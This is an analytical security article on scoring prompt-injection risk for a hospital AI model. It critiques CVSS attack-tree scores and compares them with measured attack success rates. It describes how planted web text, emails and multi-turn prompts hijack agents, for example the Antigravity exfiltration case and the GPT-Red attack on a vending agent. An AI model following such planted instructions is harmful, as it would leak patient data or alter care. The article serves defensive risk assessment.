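- Input normalisation converts prompts to a standard form, so that instructions hidden in unusual characters are less likely to work. It raises attack complexity from Low to High.
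- Human approval means that a person must confirm high-impact actions. It changes user interaction from None to Required.

For a hijacked account, multi-factor login lowers the exploitability score from 2.84 to 1.23:

E = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.27 × 0.85 = 1.23

Each control also has a cost level from 1 to 4, which reflects engineering effort, new infrastructure, daily operation and disruption to users. A level 1 control is a small configuration change that one engineer can make and users don't notice. A level 2 control adds a light service or software library, and a level 3 control takes several teams and causes noticeable friction for users. A level 4 control is an organisation-wide programme that changes how people work.

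| Control | Step it protects | Metric change | E | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-factor login | Hijacked account | PR Low → High | 2.84 → 1.23 | 3 |
| Short-lived session tokens, added to multi-factor login | Hijacked account | AC Low → High | 1.23 → 0.71 | 2 |
| Device binding, which ties a session to an approved device | Hijacked computer | AC Low → High, PR None → Low | 3.89 → 1.62 | 3 |
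| Access limits by role | Malicious user | PR Low → High | 2.84 → 1.23 | 2 |
| Narrower permissions for each key | Stolen API key | PR Low → High | 2.07 → 0.90 | 2 |
| Certificate pinning, which makes software accept only certain certificates | Man-in-the-middle attack | PR None → Low | 2.22 → 1.62 | 2 |
| Input normalisation | Injection | AC Low → High | 3.89 → 2.22 | 2 |
| Human approval, added to input normalisation | Injection | UI None → Required | 2.22 → 1.62 | 4 |

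Some of these changes fit CVSS better than others. Access limits by role fit well, because a hostile user would need a more powerful account. Multi-factor login fits less well, because it makes a basic account harder to steal, but the thief still doesn't need administrator rights, which is what a High rating means.

FIRST's *CVSS v3.1 Specification Document* accounts for mitigations in the Environmental metrics, not the Base metrics. A "base score" that includes an organisation's own controls is therefore closer to an Environmental score and isn't directly comparable with the base scores in public CVE records.

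### The four scenarios

The paper compares four sets of controls on the prompt-injection path rather than every possible combination. Impact stays at 3.60 throughout.

| Controls | E(P) | E(V*) | Path score | Base score | Cost levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.89 | 3.89 | 3.89 | 7.5 | – |
| One precondition (device binding) | 2.84 | 3.89 | 2.84 | 6.5 | 3 |
| All five preconditions | 1.62 | 2.22 | 1.62 | 5.3 | 2–3 |
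| Execution step only | 3.89 | 2.22 | 2.22 | 5.9 | 1–3 |
| All five preconditions and human approval | 1.62 | 1.62 | 1.62 | 5.3 | 2–4 |

Device binding makes it hard to get in through a hijacked computer, but an attacker can still steal an account or misuse a legitimate one, and both score 2.84. Protecting all five preconditions lowers the score of the easiest one to 1.62. The execution-only scenario adds no protection to the preconditions. It combines input normalisation, separate marked fields for instructions and data, and rules against prompts that try to override the system's own instructions.

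Human approval lowers the injection's score from 2.22 to 1.62, but the path's score doesn't change because the preconditions already limit it to 1.62. The paper's orchestration path has a similar limit. It scores 5.3 whether defenders protect all its preconditions, only its execution step, or both.

Nagaraja and Bahsi consider this an advantage. They argue that the minimum identifies the bottleneck and helps a team avoid "double-paying" for controls that don't reduce exploitability any further. They still recommend approval as a last safeguard for high-impact clinical actions.

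Their argument holds if the only aim is to lower the path score. But a second barrier can prevent harm even when it doesn't affect the minimum. If 10 in 100 attackers got past the first set of controls and a reviewer stopped half of them, 5 would succeed instead of 10. How much approval helps also depends on which controls the team already has. Approval alone would lower the base score from 7.5 to 6.5, while adding it after the execution controls would lower the score from 5.9 to 5.3.

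The cost levels don't show which defence is best either. Protecting all five preconditions takes six controls, including device binding, yet its cost of 2–3 looks no higher than the 3 for device binding alone, because the range gives only the lowest and highest levels among the six. One of the paper's research questions is which controls give the largest reduction "per unit cost", but the levels only rank the costs, so dividing by them has no clear meaning.

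Small changes to the inputs can also remove the differences between scenarios. Interception already has High complexity, the hardest value in CVSS, so certificate pinning lowers its score only because the paper treats pinning as requiring the attacker to have basic privileges. But an attacker doesn't need an account to intercept traffic. If the privileges value is left unchanged, interception stays at 2.22, and protecting all five preconditions gives 5.9, the same as the execution controls.

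The benefit of device binding depends on the hijacked computer's score of 3.89, which comes from flaws in servers. If an analyst instead scores a malicious attachment at 1.83, the path scores 6.5 with or without device binding. The faults in the majority complexity rule don't affect these scenarios, since the repaired rule gives the same path scores.

### A separate branch for indirect injection

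In the paper's tree, the attacker has to take control of a user's prompt channel before either direct or indirect injection. That makes sense for direct injection, because someone has to enter the text. But for indirect injection, an attacker who plants instructions in a knowledge base doesn't need a user's account, computer or session.

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", notes that an attacker can email an assistant and tell it what to do. Willison also describes a demonstration in which the security firm PromptArmor attacked Google's coding tool Antigravity by hiding instructions in tiny type in an online integration guide. The tool's model, Gemini, followed the instructions, collected credentials and code from the user's workspace, and sent them out through a browser. PromptArmor didn't need to take over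 the user's account or computer first.

In their companion study, Nagaraja and Bahsi describe indirect injection in much the same way. The precondition is that the system uses outside resources without cleaning their content, and the execution step is to hide an instruction in one of them. But their attack tree also puts indirect injection behind the compromised prompt channel.

The redrawn tree below uses the formulas from both papers but is not taken from either. It assumes that anyone can plant text in a source the assistant reads, such as incoming email.

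```
GOAL: interfere with medical procedures through prompt injection
      [OR]

 Direct injection   [SAND]
   P  control a user's prompt channel      3.89
      (the five preconditions)
   V  enter hostile instructions           3.89

 Indirect injection   [SAND]
   P  plant text in a source the
      assistant reads                      3.89
   V  get the model to follow the text     3.89
```

Protecting all five user-side preconditions now affects only one branch:

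E(direct) = min(1.62, 2.22) = 1.62

E(indirect) = min(3.89, 3.89) = 3.89

E(goal) = max(1.62, 3.89) = 3.89, so the base score stays at 7.5

The execution controls cover both branches, because the assistant can apply them to text from a user or from an outside source:

E(direct) = E(indirect) = min(3.89, 2.22) = 2.22, so the base score is 5.9

| Controls | Paper's tree | Redrawn tree |
|---|---|---|
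| None | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| One user-side precondition | 6.5 | 7.5 |
| All user-side preconditions | 5.3 | 7.5 |
| Execution step only | 5.9 | 5.9 |
| All user-side preconditions and human approval | 5.3 | 6.5 |
| Execution step and human approval | 5.3 | 5.3 |

Protecting all preconditions is a better choice than protecting the execution step in the paper's tree, but a worse one in the redrawn tree. Adding human approval once the preconditions were protected seemed redundant in the paper's tree, but in the redrawn tree it lowers the score from 7.5 to 6.5. The 6.5 assumes that approval changes only user interaction. If approval also made the injection more complex, the score would be 5.3.

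The reversal depends on how hard it is to plant the text. If the attacker needs a basic account to edit the knowledge base, protecting the user side gives a score of 6.5, which is still worse than the 5.9 for the execution controls. If only administrators can edit it and the assistant reads nothing else from outside, planting the text scores 1.23 and the defences return to the paper's original order. A hospital can restrict editing of its own knowledge base, but not of public web pages or patients' emails.

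### What a changed metric leaves out

Attack complexity has only two values, Low and High, so a filter that stops half of all hostile prompts and one that stops 99% can both raise it to High and give the injection a score of 2.22. Adding a second filter doesn't change the score further. The three measures in the execution-only scenario produce the same score as input normalisation alone.

A filter may not even justify rating attack complexity High. Willison notes that sellers of such filters often claim to catch 95% of attacks, which he considers a failing grade in web security. If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of getting through, an attacker who makes 50 attempts has a 92% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). That attacker can expect to succeed eventually, which arguably makes the complexity Low and leaves the base score at 7.5. Real attempts aren't independent, because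 attackers can learn from each failure. In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison (2025) reports on research in which persistent attackers bypassed many published defences.

Controls can also share a weakness. Marked fields and rules against override prompts both help only if the model keeps instructions separate from data, which language models don't do reliably. One prompt that blurs the two could defeat both controls. On the user side, multi-factor login, session tokens and access limits may all depend on the same identity service. The metrics change separately at each leaf, and the tree doesn't show that one failure could undo several of those changes.

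Some controls also give attackers a new way in. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026) describes a flaw in the coding tool Cursor, CVE-2026-22708, that let an attacker alter the environment in which commands ran. Commands on an approved list could then run the attacker's code, and the list made this easier because Cursor ran those commands without asking the user. The orchestration scenarios include a similar control, a list of permitted tasks, but treat it only as a barrier. To include the risk it creates, an analyst would have to add an attack branch under the defence, which Kordy and colleagues' trees allow.

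Nagaraja and Bahsi deliberately leave monitoring out of the exploitability score. They argue that logs, alerts and audits help a hospital respond sooner and limit the damage, but don't make a single successful attack harder. This fits what CVSS exploitability measures. But monitoring can matter a great deal when an attacker needs many attempts. In the filter example, an alert that locked the attacker out after five attempts would reduce the chance of success from 92% to 23%. A team that ranked controls by the change in score would give that alert no credit.

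The boundary isn't consistent either. The paper raises complexity for short-lived session tokens because they leave the attacker less time, but leaves the scores unchanged when API keys are replaced frequently, although this also limits how long a stolen key works.

Defences that only limit the damage don't lower the treatment scores, because the paper keeps impact fixed. Suppose the assistant could open only the current patient's record, and an analyst therefore rated the loss of confidentiality as Low. The score for a data-theft path with maximum exploitability would fall from 7.5 to 5.3. This drop is as large as the one the best set of controls achieves on the prompt-injection path, even though the injection would be no harder to carry out.

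### Removing a capability

A designer can also take away something the attack depends on. Willison identifies three conditions that together let an attacker steal data through an assistant. They form an AND node:

```
GOAL: steal private data through indirect injection   [AND]
   - the assistant reads content an attacker can influence
   - the assistant has access to private data
   - the assistant can send data to the outside
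```

If the analyst marks each condition "possible" or "impossible", as in Schneier's trees, removing any one condition makes the goal impossible by this route, however the attacker words the instructions. A CVSS exploitability score can't represent this, because every weight in its formula is above zero, so the score can't reach zero. Even if the analyst entered an exploitability score of 0 by hand, the paper's formula would still add the impact and give a base score of 3.6. The analyst should therefore delete the branch rather than lower its score.

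Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the idea to assistants that can take actions. Within one session, an assistant working without supervision should have no more than two of these properties:

- A: it processes untrustworthy input.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it changes something or communicates externally.

If a task requires all three, Meta calls for human approval or another reliable check. Meta's main example is an email assistant that receives a message with instructions to forward the inbox. The designer could let the assistant read mail only from trusted senders (removing A), run it in a test environment without real data (removing B), or let it send mail only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft (restricting C).

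The same choices apply to the healthcare assistant, which reads outside sources and patient records. A designer who wants to keep both has to restrict what it can send or change. Removing every outward route takes care because, as Willison points out, data can leave through a web request, an image that loads automatically, or a link that a user clicks. EchoLeak used an automatically loaded address. For another hypothetical assistant, which books travel, Meta suggests allowing only web addresses returned by trusted sources and none that the assistant constructs itself, which would help close that route.

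An assistant can also switch between permitted combinations. It might search the web for a treatment guideline without access to records, then disable outside communication for the rest of the session before opening a record. The guideline could still contain hostile instructions, but an assistant that followed them would be unable to send the record out.

Blocking outside communication doesn't stop an attacker who is logged in to the assistant, because the attacker can read the data in the answer on the screen. To block that route even when the injection succeeds, the hospital has to make the record platform return only records the logged-in user is entitled to see, whatever request the model sends.

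Human approval is the weakest way to satisfy the rule. Meta cautions that a user may confirm a warning without reading it. In the CVSS calculation, a clinician's careful review and a careless click both change user interaction to Required, so both get the same weight of 0.62.

The rule also protects against data theft better than against interference with medical procedures. Meta says the rule doesn't prevent misinformation in an assistant's answers, which Meta counts among the less serious results of prompt injection. In a hospital, though, a wrong answer can be the most serious result. An assistant that reads outside pages and patient records but can't act satisfies the rule, yet a planted instruction could still make it recommend a drug the patient is allergic to.

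Removing access to private data doesn't make it safe for an assistant to act, either. Willison praised the rule at first, then added a correction to *New prompt injection papers* saying that an assistant that reads untrustworthy input and can change things may do harm even without private data. For example, an assistant that books hospital appointments could cancel someone's operation without opening a medical record.

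## Do the scores predict which attacks succeed?

There is little evidence that the scores predict which attacks succeed. For ordinary software, choosing flaws by CVSS score catches more of those that attackers later exploit than choosing at random, but it also produces a great many false alarms. For indirect prompt injection, the same exploitability vector applies to two models even though a series of 15 attacks compromises one 2.3% of the time and the other 94.3% of the time. No published study seems to have compared path scores with the results of actual attacks.

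### Three meanings of exploitability

People use the word "exploitability" for at least three quantities:

- Ease is how little an attack demands of the attacker under stated assumptions. This is what CVSS rates.
- Threat is the chance that somebody will try the attack.
- The success rate is the chance that an attempt works on a particular system, with its own model, tools and safeguards.

CVSS ratings are based on assumptions that favour the attacker. FIRST tells analysts to assume that the attacker knows even the target's default defences, such as traffic limits. Whether any real attacker has or wants that knowledge is a separate question about threat.

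Suppose two hospitals run assistants that read incoming email, and indirect injection has the maximum exploitability score of 3.89 in both. The first assistant reads 1,000 hostile emails a year and follows 0.2% of them, which makes an average of two successful attacks. The second reads 20 and follows 8.5%, which makes 1.7. The score doesn't reflect how many hostile emails each assistant receives or how well its model resists them.

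FIRST says in its guide that CVSS measures severity, not risk, and "should not be used alone to assess risk". It lists exposure and threat as factors outside CVSS. Nagaraja and Bahsi nevertheless use their path scores to compare the "feasibility and likelihood" of attacks. Feasibility is close to what CVSS rates, but likelihood also depends on threat and the success rate.

### How CVSS has fared with ordinary software

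In *My Software has a Vulnerability, should I Worry?*, Allodi and Massacci (2013) compared the 49,599 flaws in their copy of the NVD with 1,277 flaws that the security firm Symantec had seen in real attacks. They treated a CVSS score of 6 or more as a prediction that attackers would exploit the flaw. This rule caught 78.7% of the exploited flaws, but it also flagged 55.6% of the others.

Those figures are less impressive given that 56% of all the flaws scored 6 or more, so a random selection of the same size would have caught about 56% of the exploited ones. Of the roughly 28,000 flaws the rule flagged, only about 3.6% appeared in Symantec's records.

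Allodi and Massacci then ran a case-control study. They randomly sampled flaws from the vulnerability databases, matched them to exploited flaws by technical characteristics, and checked whether high scores still went with exploitation. Patching by CVSS score alone reduced the risk by about 3%. Inclusion in a black-market exploit kit was a far better guide to which flaws were exploited. Symantec had recorded attacks on 76% of the flaws in these kits, but on only 2% of those listed in the NVD and in neither of the two exploit databases.

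These tests mostly concern the overall CVSS score, while an attack tree uses the exploitability sub-score. Allodi and Massacci cite earlier work by Bozorgi and colleagues, who found that the sub-score did not correlate well with whether exploit code had been published. Allodi and Massacci add that the problem could be the code database rather than the sub-score, since researchers publish exploits to show their skill and criminals may never use them. Both studies used an older version of CVSS, and Symantec's records left out attacks by individual hackers on specific companies.

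### Prediction with EPSS

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) is a machine-learning model that estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a given CVE somewhere in the world within the next 30 days. FIRST publishes new estimates daily. The model's inputs include the description of the flaw, the time since publication and reports of attacks.

*Vulnerability Management Chaining* (2025) gives the two usual measures for such a system. Coverage is the share of exploited flaws that a rule selects, and efficiency is the share of selected flaws that attackers exploit. A rule that selects every flaw has perfect coverage but very low efficiency. A third measure, effort, is the share of all flaws that a rule selects.

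Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4*, from the company that develops the model, compares EPSS with the common policy of fixing everything that scores 7 or higher:

| Rule | Effort | Efficiency | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS score of 7 or higher | 50.7% | About 6% | 74.6% |
| EPSS version 4, at a similar level of coverage | 6% | 47% | Roughly the same |

For every 1,000 CVEs, the CVSS rule selects 507, and attackers exploit about 30 of those within a month. EPSS selects 60, and attackers exploit about 28 of those. *Predictive Vulnerability Scoring System* (Roytman and Jacobs, 2019) had already reported low efficiency for the CVSS rule, at 5–7%, with coverage of 45–65%.

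Version 5 of EPSS followed in June 2026. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports that it scored 0.633, against 0.514 for version 4 on the same data, on a measure of how well a model ranks exploited flaws above the rest. A random ranking would score about 0.025. All of these results come from the model's developers.

In an outside test, EPSS had a smaller and less certain advantage. Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026), in *Ties at the Top*, reconstructed the scores that each CVE had 30 days after publication, so that later information couldn't affect the ranking. They used CVSS and EPSS version 4 separately to select 5% of the CVEs, then counted how many from each selection entered the US agency CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities during the following 180 days.

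| CVEs published | Selected by each system | Later entered the catalogue | Caught by CVSS | Caught by EPSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 March to 31 December 2025 | 1,919 of 38,368 | 40 | 5 | 16 |
| January to March 2026 | 758 of 15,141 | 11 | 4 | 3 |

A random 5% of the 2025 flaws would have included two of the 40 on average, so CVSS did somewhat better than chance and EPSS did much better. In 2026, CVSS caught one more flaw than EPSS, but that difference means little with only 11 flaws. Together, the two systems missed 21 of the 40 flaws in 2025 and 6 of the 11 in 2026.

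Like Nagaraja and Bahsi's path scores, CVSS scores produced too many ties. In the 2025 group, 1,678 of the 1,919 places went to flaws that scored 9.8. More flaws had that score than there were places left, so Martinuz and Ceravolo broke the tie by publication date. Other choices among the tied flaws would have caught between three and nine of the 40, still fewer than the 16 for EPSS. In the 2026 group the range was one to five, so the tie-breaking rule alone could determine which system looked better.

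The scores also change over time. CVE-2025-68613 had an EPSS probability of 3.5% a week after publication and 63.8% after 30 days. Over the same three weeks, its CVSS score fell from 9.9 to 8.8 because a NIST rating replaced another provider's, and the flaw dropped out of the CVSS selection. CISA added the flaw to its catalogue in March 2026.

EPSS has limits of its own. *FORGE* (2026), a paper on automated testing of exploits, points out that EPSS counts the existence of exploit code as evidence without checking that the code works. It also cites findings that EPSS scores are often low or missing when a serious flaw enters CISA's catalogue. A high EPSS probability means that attackers will probably use the flaw against someone, but it doesn't predict whether they will succeed against a particular hospital.

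EPSS also can't supply the missing likelihoods in Nagaraja and Bahsi's trees. It covers only published CVEs, and the CVEs in the trees come from other products. An EPSS score for the Ivanti gateway flaw would reflect attackers' interest in breaking into Ivanti gateways, not in planting instructions in a hospital's knowledge base.

### Measured success of prompt injection

There is now direct evidence of how often prompt injection succeeds, although not from hospitals. The largest published test is a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan with AI developers and government institutes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 of those attempts succeeded.

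Each scenario gave the model an ordinary task, such as sorting email, and let the participant write one piece of outside content, such as the body of a message. The participant could read the preceding conversation and knew which harmful action to aim for. An attempt generally succeeded only if the model took that action and its final answer to the user showed no sign of it. Participants saw the model's responses and could revise their text as often as they liked, with a $40,000 prize pool as an incentive to keep trying.

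Attacks succeeded most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro (8.5% of 19,600 attempts) and least often against Claude Opus 4.5 (0.5% of 12,000). Attackers found at least one working injection against Gemini in all 37 scenarios and against Opus in 13 of them.

These rates are lower than a hospital might expect because an attack counts as successful only if the model's answer also conceals the harmful action. Gemini took the harmful action about 16% of the time, but in nearly half of those cases its answer did not conceal it. The most robust models, including Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, took the harmful action 1–3% of the time. An altered prescription can hurt a patient even if the assistant mentions the change, so the rates of harmful action are the relevant ones when nobody reads the answer in time.

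These models are already old. The competition now recurs, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes several rounds in 2026. Developers also test newer models on attacks collected by Gray Swan. The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) describes one such test, with 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios. Anthropic published the results, in which its own models did best. Gray Swan has since begun publishing its own comparison, the Frontier Hazard Tracker. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* and Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* repeat some of its figures.

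| Model | Published by | Compromised within 15 attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Anthropic | 20.0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Gray Swan | 2.3% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Gray Swan | 2.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Gray Swan | 64.7% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | Gray Swan | 94.3% |

The two publishers may have used different sets of attacks, so small differences between their rows aren't meaningful. The 2.3% and 94.3% figures both come from Gray Swan, and the gap between them is far too large to be an artifact of the test.

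The evidence for the GPT-6 generation is weaker. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Sol failed on 2.87% of indirect injections and the related model Luna on 4.20%. Cross takes these figures from a blog's analysis of OpenAI's system card, the safety report that accompanies a model, and doesn't say how many attempts were made.

Software around the model can matter as much as the model. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that in Anthropic's test of assistants that browse the web, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 3.7% of the time without extra safeguards. With one filter on incoming text and another on risky actions, none succeeded across 129 scenarios. The true success rate could still be above zero. If the scenarios were a random sample, a true rate of 2.3% would produce no successes about one time in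 20.

The more serious doubt is whether the attacks in a test adapt to the defence. A static test replays a fixed list of attacks, while in an adaptive test the attacker revises the attack based on how the defended system responds, as a motivated criminal would. Dziemian and colleagues cite work in which adaptive attacks bypassed defences with a reported attack success rate of 0% in earlier tests.

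OpenAI has automated this kind of testing with GPT-Red, a model trained to attack other models while they are trained to resist it. Against GPT-5.1, it found successful indirect injections in more scenarios than human testers did, according to The Hacker News' *OpenAI’s GPT-Red Automates Prompt Injection Testing to Harden GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026). After practising in simulation, it also attacked a vending machine run by an AI agent and achieved all three of its goals, including buying a $100 item for 50 cents.

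### What repetition does

As with the filter that stops 95% of attacks, a low success rate protects little if the attacker can keep trying. If each attempt works with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

At 0.5%, the rate for Opus 4.5 in the competition, 100 attempts give 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰ = 39%.

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
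|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 2% | 18% | 86% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 39% | 99% |
| 8.5% | 59% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

If each attempt has a 0.5% chance of success, the attacker needs 139 attempts for an even chance of succeeding at least once. At 8.5%, the attacker needs eight. Reaching 139 different conversations with a hospital's assistant may be much harder than sending 139 emails, which costs almost nothing.

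Real attempts aren't independent, though, because a few hostile texts work often and most hardly ever work. Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks from the competition on the models they had originally worked against. On the Claude and GPT models, these attacks worked again at least half the time, although the average attempt on those models had a very low chance of success.

This changes the calculation a good deal. Suppose each text an attacker writes has a 1% chance of being effective, where an effective text works half the time and the rest never work. The average success rate is again 0.5%. An attacker who writes 100 different texts and tries each once has a 39% chance of at least one success. An attacker who plants a single text in a page that the assistant reads 100 times has only about a 1% chance, because that text is almost certainly one that never works. If it is effective,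 the assistant will follow it about 50 times.

Whether an attack succeeds depends on the target as well as the attack text. In Gray Swan's test, 0.2% of attacks on Opus 5 succeeded on the first attempt. If attempts were independent, the success rate within 15 attempts would be 3.0%, but the measured rate was 2.0%. Rounding explains some of the gap. The rest would be expected if successes cluster in a few weak scenarios and the other scenarios resist every attack.

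Attackers benefit from learning which methods work. In the competition, successes against several models rose faster after participants had made thousands of attempts, perhaps because they had found a working method and begun to reuse it. One template, with only small changes in wording, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. A single participant contributed all 63 attacks based on it. The 39% is therefore too high for an attacker who repeats one untested text, and too low for an attacker who has bought a text already known to work.

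### One vector for very different systems

Nagaraja and Bahsi's score of 3.89 for indirect injection is calculated from values that don't depend on which model the assistant uses. A hospital could reduce the chance of compromise in 15 attacks from 94.3% to 2.3% by replacing Nemotron 3.5 Super VL with Gemini 4 Argon, but the path score would not change.

An analyst who knew the measured success rates might want to set complexity to Low for Nemotron and High for Argon, giving them scores of 3.89 and 2.22. The majority complexity rule would overwrite that choice. Even without the rule, two values can't represent a range from 2% to 94%, and CVSS has no agreed success rate at which Low becomes High.

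Some defences do lower the path score. Filters like those around Opus 5, which reduce the attack success rate from 3.7% to around zero, would count as controls on the execution step and lower the base score from 7.5 to 5.9. But replacing a model that nearly always fails to resist the attack with one that rarely fails doesn't change the score.

The equal scores for the two models don't reflect how long an attack takes, which determines whether a hospital can notice it and respond. One defense of the scores is that CVSS assumes a capable attacker with time to spare, who may well break into either model with enough attempts, so a lower success rate means only a slower attack. But in some of the competition's scenarios, every attempt on Opus 4.5 failed.

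### Why measured rates mislead too

A success rate describes one model, in one configuration, on one set of tasks, against one group of attackers, and all of these can change within months. These limits are easy to miss because the rate comes from counted results, which makes it look more solid than a CVSS vector.

Models change fastest. On a test of direct injection, OpenAI reported one-sixth as many failures for GPT-5.6 Sol as for GPT-5.5, which was released four months earlier. It called GPT-5.6 Sol its most robust model to date. In Anthropic's comparison, GPT-5.6 Sol's failure rate was ten times that of Opus 5. Both reports can be true because the tests used different attacks and compared GPT-5.6 Sol with different models.

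The choice of attacks can change a model's attack success rate. Opus 4.5 had a rate of 0.5% in the competition, where every failed experiment by a beginner counts as an attempt. When Dziemian and colleagues tested it on 2,679 attacks that had already worked on at least one model, its rate was 2.5%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate rose from 8.5%, the highest in the competition, to 45%, but Qwen3 VL had the highest rate in the second test, at 53%.

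Success rates also varied by task. Across all models in the competition, attacks succeeded in 4.8% of attempts on assistants that call tools, 3.1% on those that operate a screen and 2.5% on those that write code. Opus 4.5 was more vulnerable when operating a screen than when calling tools, while most other models were the reverse. A hospital's assistant mostly calls tools, so a model's overall rate could understate the assistant's risk if coding tasks lowered that rate.

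A study by the technology company Cisco shows the effect of the attacker's persistence within one conversation. Cisco tested 15 models with 30,090 single prompts and with 1,456 longer conversations in which the attacker could rephrase and build up gradually. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* gives these results, among others:

| Model | Single prompt | Longer conversation |
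|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.6% | 16.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.3% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 34.1% | 88.3% |
| Nova Micro | 64.9% | 30.9% |

Nova Micro was the weakest of these five models against single prompts but the third strongest in longer conversations. Turning on Grok 4.1 Fast's reasoning mode cut the success rate of attacks in conversations from 88.3% to 43.5%. According to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026), none of the public benchmarks or model documentation Cisco reviewed showed this kind of difference between settings. Cisco's attackers typed directly to the model, so the figures apply to a hostile user of the assistant, not to attacks through a planted page.

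The competition's rates could be too high or too low for a real hospital. Participants knew the conversation and the exact action to trigger, which an outsider would have to find out. Dziemian and colleagues therefore regard their figures as an upper bound on vulnerability within a single turn. But the rates average over many unskilled attempts, so a specialist could do better. Gray Swan also gives developers the successful attacks on their own models. A later model trained on such attacks could do well on a stored test but worse against new attacks. Dziemian and colleagues warn against reading the absolute rates as measures of security in real deployments.

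Almost all of these tests also start after the hostile text has reached the model. In Nagaraja and Bahsi's terms, they measure the execution step and leave out the precondition. If an attacker has a 10% chance of getting a planted page into the assistant's search results, and the model then follows the text 2% of the time, the attack succeeds 0.2% of the time. The chance of getting the page into the results can't be found in a system card, because it depends on the hospital.

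### Attacks outside the laboratory

Researchers found EchoLeak and reported it to Microsoft, so it shows that an attack on a widely used product was possible, but not that criminals used it. Evidence about real attackers is growing, but it consists of individual cases rather than rates.

According to Help Net Security, the security organisation OWASP listed plausible threats in its 2025 report on AI agents, while the 2026 edition lists CVEs, suppliers' warnings and reports of breaches for nearly every category of risk. OWASP links prompt injection to six of its ten categories, yet the most concrete cases in the news report are attacks on the software supply chain. In one, attackers stole a publishing key and put a backdoor into LiteLLM, a component that many AI agents use to reach their models, without needing a model to obey hidden text. People downloaded the backdoored version nearly 47,000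 times within three hours.

Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reports that criminals are developing tools to use injection against AI agents. This is evidence of a threat, but there is no count of how often the tools have been used or how often they worked. A hospital can look up an EPSS probability for an ordinary CVE, based on records of thousands of exploited flaws, but it has no comparable estimate for injection into its own assistant.

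### The missing test

A direct test of the method would compare path scores with measured attack success on the same system. There is no known comparison of this kind for Nagaraja and Bahsi's scores or for similar scores on attack trees, although one may exist.

The scores of the undefended paths would be hard to test because they predict so little. Thirteen of the 15 branches have the same score, so the scores predict only that prompt flooding is harder than those 13 and that intercepting a web session is harder still. If success rates across the 13 branches ranged from 1% to 90%, that wouldn't contradict the scores, but it would show how much they leave out.

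The scores for the defended versions of the prompt-injection path give more specific predictions. The base score is 5.3 with all five preconditions protected and 5.9 with controls on the prompts alone, so protecting all five should stop more attacks. Adding human approval to the protected preconditions leaves the score at 5.3, so the approval step should make no difference. A team could check both predictions on a copy of the assistant with invented patient records. The team would give the same testers the same number of hours against each version, let them choose between direct and indirect injection, and count the harmful actions that the assistant completed.

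## What can a team use beside or instead of these scores?

The best alternative depends on whether the assistant has been built yet. Once a team can attack a test copy, it can measure success rates to distinguish attacks that have the same CVSS score. Before then, every alternative relies on judgement, as these scores do.

The simplest alternative is the likelihood-times-impact rating from the companion study by Nagaraja and Bahsi. OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) raises a flaw's CVSS score according to what an AI agent can do. Promptfoo's *Risk Scoring* describes a vendor's scheme that adds measured success to a severity rating. *Atag* (Gandhi, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) presents ATAG, a tool that generates attack graphs from facts about a deployment. Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) produces a decision instead of a number.

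| Method | Inputs | Calculation | Output | Evidence of validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood × impact | Two ratings from 1 to 5 | Multiply, using the easiest path | 1 to 25 | None yet; expert review planned |
| AIVSS | CVSS 4.0 score, ten ratings of the agent, exploit maturity, mitigations | Add an uplift, then scale for mitigations | 0 to 10 | Mitigation values still need calibration |
| Promptfoo | Severity, measured success rate, difficulty for a human | Add four components | 0 to 10 | None in the documentation |
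| ATAG | Facts about agents, connections and flaws | Apply logical rules | A graph of attack paths | Two case studies of generating graphs |
| SSVC | Answers to set questions | Follow a decision tree | A priority for action | Version for AI agents still a draft |

### Likelihood times impact

Nagaraja and Bahsi base likelihood on how much the attacker must know about clinical procedures and how difficult the attack is technically. If several paths lead to the same harm, they normally rate the easiest. They worked out four risks for the goal of interfering with medical procedures:

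| Risk | Main route | Likelihood | Impact | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misdiagnosis of a critical illness | Prompt injection | 4 | 5 | 20 |
| Corrupted medication advice | Prompt injection | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Unauthorised procedures | Prompt injection and orchestrator manipulation | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| One patient's data affecting another's care | Poor session management | 3 | 3 | 9 |

These ratings distinguish between harms that the CVSS method groups under one goal with a single impact score of 3.60. A hospital could use them to prioritize a missed stroke over a confused chat history.

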